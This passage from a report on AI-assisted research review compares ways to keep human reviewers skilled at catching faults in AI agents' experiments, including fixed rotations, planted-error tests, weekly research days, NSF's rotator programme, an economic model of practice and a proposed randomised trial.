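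### Keeping the hardest projects with one reviewer

Farid and colleagues suggest that hospitals might assign the sickest patients to doctors starting a block of shifts. A review team could likewise assign its hardest projects to reviewers who have just returned from experiments. On an eight-month cycle, these reviewers have six months before they leave again, so a three-month project that begins in the first three will keep the same reviewer throughout. If departures are staggered, someone returns about every 20 days, so a difficult project need not wait long for a suitable reviewer.

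Reviewers would take only short projects in their last few weeks before leaving. In the worked model, this arrangement also gives the hardest work to people whose experimental skills are freshest. It works less well on a four-month cycle, where a three-month project fits only if it starts on the day the reviewer returns.

Some projects will last longer than any gap. A reviewer could keep one of these during the hands-on period and spend perhaps half a day a week on it. That takes two of the 20 working days in a four-week period, which is reasonable for a project with a complicated history. Three such projects would take up nearly a third of the period.

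The French intensive care results are a reason not to neglect the easy projects. If a team protects its hardest work from handovers, most handovers will involve routine projects, which senior staff are least likely to check. The team could have a second person recheck a small random sample of the routine results that each new reviewer approves in the first month.

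## Fixed schedules, tests and divided time compared

A team could avoid most handovers by giving every reviewer one day a week for experiments, or by having some people review permanently while others experiment. It could also wait until a test shows that a reviewer is missing more errors, and move only that person. These alternatives to a fixed rotation differ in how much skill they preserve, how often projects change hands, how much they cost and how easily people can evade them near a deadline.

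### Rotation on a fixed calendar

A fixed rotation schedule works even if nobody can tell who is losing skill. Reviewers who have become worse at finding errors may also be bad at noticing their own decline. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rotations, like planted errors and audits, don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they still work after that judgement has declined.

The drawback is that a calendar also moves people who have lost nothing, and every move causes handovers.

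Managers under deadline pressure will want to postpone hands-on periods, and two one-month postponements turn a three-month gap into five months. But everyone can see when a hands-on period due in March did not happen, so a team can attach a consequence to missing it. For example, a reviewer more than a month overdue could approve results only jointly with a colleague who is up to date, much as reactor operators who miss their shifts must work under supervision. It is harder to spot a researcher who has officially left review but spends half of each day answering questions about old projects, though a simple log of hours would help.

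### Returning after a failed test

With test-based returns, only researchers who need hands-on time get it, which is useful because people forget at different rates. In the 1996 flight simulator experiment, monitoring improved both when everyone returned to manual control at a set time and when only people with poor results did.

A practical test could start with two copies of an experiment that several people have checked and found sound. A colleague leaves one copy unchanged. In the other, the colleague adds 40 of the 200 test questions to the training data and retrains the model, so the score rises because the model has already seen some of the questions. A reviewer receives one of the copies, with the code and data but without the AI monitor, and has to decide whether the result is sound and explain any fault. The full test repeats this with many experiments and several kinds of error.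 *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* also suggests planting sign errors and unsuitable statistical tests.

The score must count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error. A standard measure is

*d′* = *z*(share of faulty cases flagged) − *z*(share of sound cases flagged)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer flags 50% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.64. Another flags 80% and 30%, for a *d′* of 1.37. The second reviewer finds more errors but is worse at telling faulty work from sound work.

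A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can't show a small decline in one person's skill. In an example by Gan and Gan, reviewers who detect 50% of errors lose 15% of their trained skill in one period without practice. Their detection rate would fall to about 45%, and their *d′* by 0.12. But someone whose skill has not changed will often find 45 errors on one test and 55 on another by luck, and the number of false alarms also varies. Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′* at about 0.25 for a single test. The standard error of the difference between two tests is therefore about 0.35, about three times the decline.

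Suppose a team sends back any reviewer who finds fewer than 45 of the 100 errors. It will send back about 14% of the reviewers whose true detection rate is still 50%, and miss more than half of those whose rate has fallen to 45%. To detect that decline reliably (four times out of five), each of the two tests would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases. At 15 minutes a case, one such test would take almost two working years. The 200-case version takes 50 hours, but it reliably detects only a drop as large as 50% to about 16%.

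Test results are more useful when a team averages them over several people. If 12 reviewers take the 200-case test and their skill falls by 15% in each of three periods, the average decline should be clear. Tests are therefore better for checking whether a schedule works than for deciding who has to leave review next week.

Tests also measure only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and by the time a reviewer does badly, they may already have missed real errors. Because half of the test cases are faulty, people will look harder at them than at their usual work. To measure everyday attention, a team could plant a few errors in the normal queue and remove them before anyone relies on the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

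Tests with the monitor switched on are also useful. In Gan and Gan's example with a medium-strength monitor, reviewers and monitor together should detect 91% of errors if their evidence is independent. If they detect only 80%, they do no better than the monitor alone, either because the reviewers notice the same things as the monitor or because they defer to it. Having reviewers run experiments may not fix either problem.

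Evasion is easy, because a manager who can't spare a reviewer will argue that a bad score was bad luck, and may be right.

### Divided time every week

A reviewer who runs experiments every Friday has no long gap in which to forget how, and doesn't need to hand over projects. Getting started again also takes little time, because the software has hardly changed since the week before.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has used a version of this arrangement for its program officers. They organize the review of research proposals and recommend which to fund, so they judge other people's research. The Independent Research/Development program lets them continue their own. In *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?*, Lerner (2015) testified to Congress as NSF's Inspector General that participants could spend up to 50 of 250 working days a year (20%) on the program. According to NSF's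 *Rotator Program*, a participant's plan may cover time, travel and research costs, and needs advance approval, typically every year.

Travel for the programme cost $1.8 million in 2010, or about $5,700 for each of the 314 participants. Staff time probably cost more. If every participant had used all the time allowed, NSF would have given up about 63 working years.

In 2016, 35% of NSF's 506 program directors were *rotators*, temporary staff mostly on loan from universities, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018). Rotators usually stay for one or two years and then return to research, so this is a slow form of rotation in which review is the temporary job. They often share a program with permanent staff, who know its history.

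The research time was open to permanent staff too, but Lerner reported that rotators and visiting scientists took 90% of the trips in 2010. Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues (*The new needs friends*, 2023) looked up permanent program officers in a publication database and found that most had published nothing since joining. Trips and papers are imperfect measures of research, but people with a laboratory to return to seem to have used the programme far more. If an alignment team only permits a research day, many reviewers will probably not take it.

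NSF knows little about what the research time achieves. A 2012 audit by Lerner's office found that the agency had not identified the programme's goals or fully assessed its effect on workload. NSF then tightened its controls and encouraged fewer, longer trips. From 2017, it also limited rotators with new agreements to 12 paid trips home a year. These changes were meant to save money, but they also moved the programme towards longer blocks of research. GAO's summary of NSF's 2022 evaluation of rotators reports benefits for cost, partnerships and diversity, but mentions no measure of how well rotators judge proposals.

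Other studies measure what universities gain. *Learning by Seconding* reports that the colleagues of returning rotators raise considerably more research money than similar scientists. *The Value of Insiders as Mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris, 2020) found a similar benefit for new assistant professors. Neither result shows that doing research makes someone a better reviewer.

The best evidence on that comes from Lampraki and colleagues, who studied NSF grants from 2000 to 2012. They compared 19,380 grants handled by rotators with 3,113 handled by permanent staff in programmes without rotators. To measure novelty, they calculated what share of recent journal abstracts bore little resemblance to the grant's abstract. This share was 10 percentage points higher for the rotators' grants. The difference was 25 points when they compared grants with earlier grants from the same programme. NSF assigns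 proposals by topic and expertise, so rotators probably did not simply receive more novel proposals.

Permanent staff also chose more novel grants in years when a rotator worked in their programme, by 6.4 points on the first measure and 1.8 on the second. This effect is less certain, since it almost disappeared on the first measure when Lampraki and colleagues used a different comparison group.

However, a rotator who chooses unusual proposals may or may not be good at finding flaws. Rotators also bring new contacts, whom they can ask to review proposals. More direct evidence on finding flaws comes from an interview in which a rotator recalled having to explain to a permanent colleague, who thought a proposal was terrific, why its science was bad. Another said that permanent staff keep up through meetings and reading, but "that is not the same thing as actually working in the field."

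NSF may soon cut its number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, reports that an internal memo announced the cut. Comparing grants from before and after the cut could be informative, although NSF has changed in other ways at the same time.

For an alignment reviewer, one day a week may be too little to make progress on an experiment. An experiment that needs 15 working days would take 15 weeks. Training runs can continue between those days, but a fault that takes three days to trace will take three weeks. The reviewer also never gets a longer break from AI-assisted review, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough to offset this. The study of hospital physicians' clinical days doesn't show whether spreading practice out is better than doing it in blocks.

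Divided time is also the easiest arrangement to evade. Urgent reviews can take up one Friday after another without anyone missing a scheduled date. A team could require plans in advance, as NSF does, with each reviewer naming an experiment and a completion date.

### Permanent specialists

Permanent specialists provide the most continuity, because a reviewer can follow a project from first result to last and an experimenter never has to abandon a half-finished run. People can also stay in the job they do best. Reviewers and experimenters can still learn from each other if they sit together, as NSF's permanent staff may have learned from rotators.

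Separate roles also protect independence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work whose approval would benefit them. Lerner describes a failure of this kind at NSF, where a rotator reviewed a proposal containing a letter of support she had written. Similarly, a reviewer who also runs experiments should not judge results that build on their own experiments.

However, specialisation does not build or maintain the reviewers' own practical skill. It works well while the reviewers are former experimenters, and less well once the team hires people straight into review. A laboratory could refill the review group with experienced experimenters every few years, but only if it still employs enough of them. Agents now do most of the experiments, so the human experimental group is an obvious place to save money. The arrangement can fail without anyone breaking a rule if managers stop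 replacing experimenters who leave.

| Arrangement | Reviewers' practical skill | Continuity | Main cost | Under deadline pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Probably maintained if each period includes a full experiment | Handovers every cycle | Absent reviewers and start-up time | Easy to postpone, but visibly |
| Return after a failed test | May fall well before a test shows it | Few handovers, at short notice | Test cases and reviewers' hours | Easy to dismiss a bad score |
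| Divided time | Depends on whether people use the time | Good | Less review time and slow experiments | Easy to lose without notice |
| Permanent specialists | Likely to fade unless new reviewers have experimental experience | Best | Salaries for a separate experimental group | Managers can let the group shrink |

A fixed calendar is the best default if practical skill is the priority, mainly because people can see when a rotation is late. Tests with planted errors can then show whether the team as a whole needs shorter gaps between rotations. Divided time suits a reviewer whose project is too complicated to hand over.

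### Scarce reviewers and growing output

Experiments take researchers' time away from review, and agents keep producing more work to check. If researchers spend a quarter of their time on experiments, cancelling the rotation would raise review capacity by a third.

That gain would not last long. If the agents' output doubled every six months, it would grow by a third in two and a half months, and the team would then be as far behind as before, with no practice to maintain its skills. The team needs another way to deal with growth, such as checking a sample of routine results and reading only the most consequential ones in full. This works better when the reviewers are skilled, which is a reason to protect their skills.

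This reply is weaker in a short emergency. If a laboratory is about to release a model and will use the results even if no one has checked them, two more months of full review may be worth more than practice. A team can therefore let someone outside the project approve a single postponement with a new date.

### Experiments that no longer resemble the agents' work

In the August project, agents made 1,601 attempts at training a model, while a person might manage three or four in a month. Some faults appear only at the larger scale. For example, if 1,600 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will typically be more than three standard deviations above the average. Someone who has only ever compared three methods may not realise that luck alone can produce such a high score.

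Much of what a researcher learns from a small experiment still applies to reviewing agents' work, since leaked test data spoils a result whether a person or an agent leaked it. Heart surgeons also seem to have kept up their skill through related operations. To learn about problems of scale, the researcher could examine one of the agents' own projects in detail, for example by rerunning the ten best attempts with new random seeds and counting how many still look good.

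Gan and Gan add that a team does not have to keep every task people once learned from, because simulations or diagnostic exercises may work as well. They cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional training. If running experiments by hand stops improving error detection, a team should replace it with something that does. The team would need test results to know when this had happened.

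### Staff who would rather stay put

Some reviewers dislike debugging, and some experimenters would be unhappy reviewing. Practice that people resent may do little good, especially if they can have an AI do it without anyone noticing. Others may worry about losing influence while they are away. A permanent NSF employee told GAO that she saw no chance of promotion because she believed rotators in executive posts were always replaced by other rotators.

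A team can reduce these worries by having its leaders rotate first and by letting people choose their experiment and keep their title and their say over hiring and priorities. Someone who still refuses could become a permanent reviewer, provided they share important decisions with a colleague who has recently run experiments. A few such exceptions are manageable, but if most senior staff take them, the rotation will train only people with little authority over what the team approves.

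Hands-on time may attract other staff. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai model two firms that pay the same market wage, so workers choose between them partly by the skills each job builds. This gives firms a reason to offer more practice, especially to skilled workers whose ability is close to the AI's. But if workers care little about future skills, competition leads firms to offer less practice, because trained workers may leave.

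### Why an employer may not pay for practice

The same paper explains why a firm may neglect its workers' skills even if they never leave. In its model, an AI does a task better than the worker but fails with probability π, in which case the worker takes over. The firm chooses what share of the work, *h*, to give the worker before any failure. Giving the worker a larger share lowers output today and helps only if the AI fails later.

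An additional unit of skill therefore brings in revenue in proportion to π. If failures become ten times rarer, that revenue falls to a tenth. Meanwhile, the share of work needed to keep the worker's skill steady rises:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ is the rate of learning. With the values in one of the paper's examples (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), the required share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, practice becomes more necessary but the firm gains less from it. With the example's other values, the firm stops investing in practice once it expects the AI to fail about 10% of the time or less.

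However, alignment reviewers use their skill on every report, not only when the AI monitor fails, so a laboratory has more reason to pay for practice than the model implies. The model also counts only the firm's own revenue, while a flawed safety result may harm people outside the laboratory. In Gan and Gan's example with a medium-strength checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps enough skill to detect 23% of them when the checker fails, instead of 50%. Self-interest may therefore not lead a laboratory to maintain enough skill, and a regulator or outside evaluator could require a minimum level of unaided detection.

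In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose building practice into everyday work. They suggest that a system that divides tasks between people and AI should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, solely to maintain their skills. Without this practice, they warn, people may be able to delegate work but not judge the result. They also propose asking experts to justify their judgements in writing or describe in advance how a decision might fail. For junior staff, the system would choose tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdraw AI help.

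An alignment team could adopt this by reserving a few experiments for people. A reviewer would then have to hand a task back to avoid the practice, which is more noticeable than skipping a Friday. Tomašev and colleagues describe the drawback as "minor inefficiencies", but they don't estimate its size or say how many tasks people need. If 12 researchers each run three 100-hour experiments a year, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed, the experiments would cost $540,000 a year. Agents could do the same experiments for a small fraction of that. The expense may be justified, but a team should budget for it openly, or it will be cut first when money is short.

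### A trial that alignment teams could run

No one has compared these arrangements among people who review AI research. A trial could randomly assign reviewers to three groups for a year:

| Group | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 12 weeks of review, then 4 weeks of experiments |
| Divided time | 30 hours of review and 10 hours of experiments every week |
| Comparison | 30 hours of review and 10 hours of planning or writing every week |

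Everyone reviews for three quarters of the time, so a difference between the first two groups would come from how they schedule their hands-on work. The comparison group shows whether running experiments helps more than just changing tasks, which the 1996 experiment could not establish. A rule that sends people back based on test scores does not need its own group, because the scores will show whom it would have sent back and when.

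All reviewers would take an unaided test with planted errors at the start and again every four months. Each test should use new cases and include some faults that agents have produced recently. Test dates should fall at different points in the rotation cycle for different people, because testing everyone just after a hands-on period would make rotation look more effective than it is. Scorers should not know which group a reviewer belongs to.

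The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. With 200 cases in each test and six people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if it were at least as large as one group finding 50% of errors at the end of the year and another finding 29%. With 24 people per group, it could detect a difference between 50% and 39%. These estimates assume that everyone in a group changes by the same amount, so the real trial would need to be somewhat larger, and several laboratories would have to take part. They could shorten the tests by using cases that take five minutes each, but this would make the tests less like real reviews.

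The laboratories should analyse people by the group they were assigned to, even if some skip their experiments. Otherwise rotation might look good only because the busiest reviewers dropped out of it. The laboratories should also log hands-on hours and any debugging done by AI. If people in the divided-time group complete only half of their hands-on hours, that is an important finding about how the arrangement works under pressure. Other useful outcomes to measure are delays, staff departures, and serious faults found after approval.

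If laboratories won't assign individuals at random, they could randomise the order in which teams start rotating. Gan and Gan propose this design, known as a stepped wedge, for introducing an automated checker. Every team eventually starts rotating, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. The analysis has to account for the date, because agents and their faults will change during the year.

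Gan and Gan also suggest randomising training separately, with half of each group spending two hours a week diagnosing faulty runs. These runs would contain different kinds of error from those in the tests. If people who train this way but run no experiments do as well as those who run experiments, laboratories could replace much of the rotation with this cheaper exercise. If the comparison group finds as many errors at the end of the year as at the start, a 12-week gap is probably shorter than necessary.
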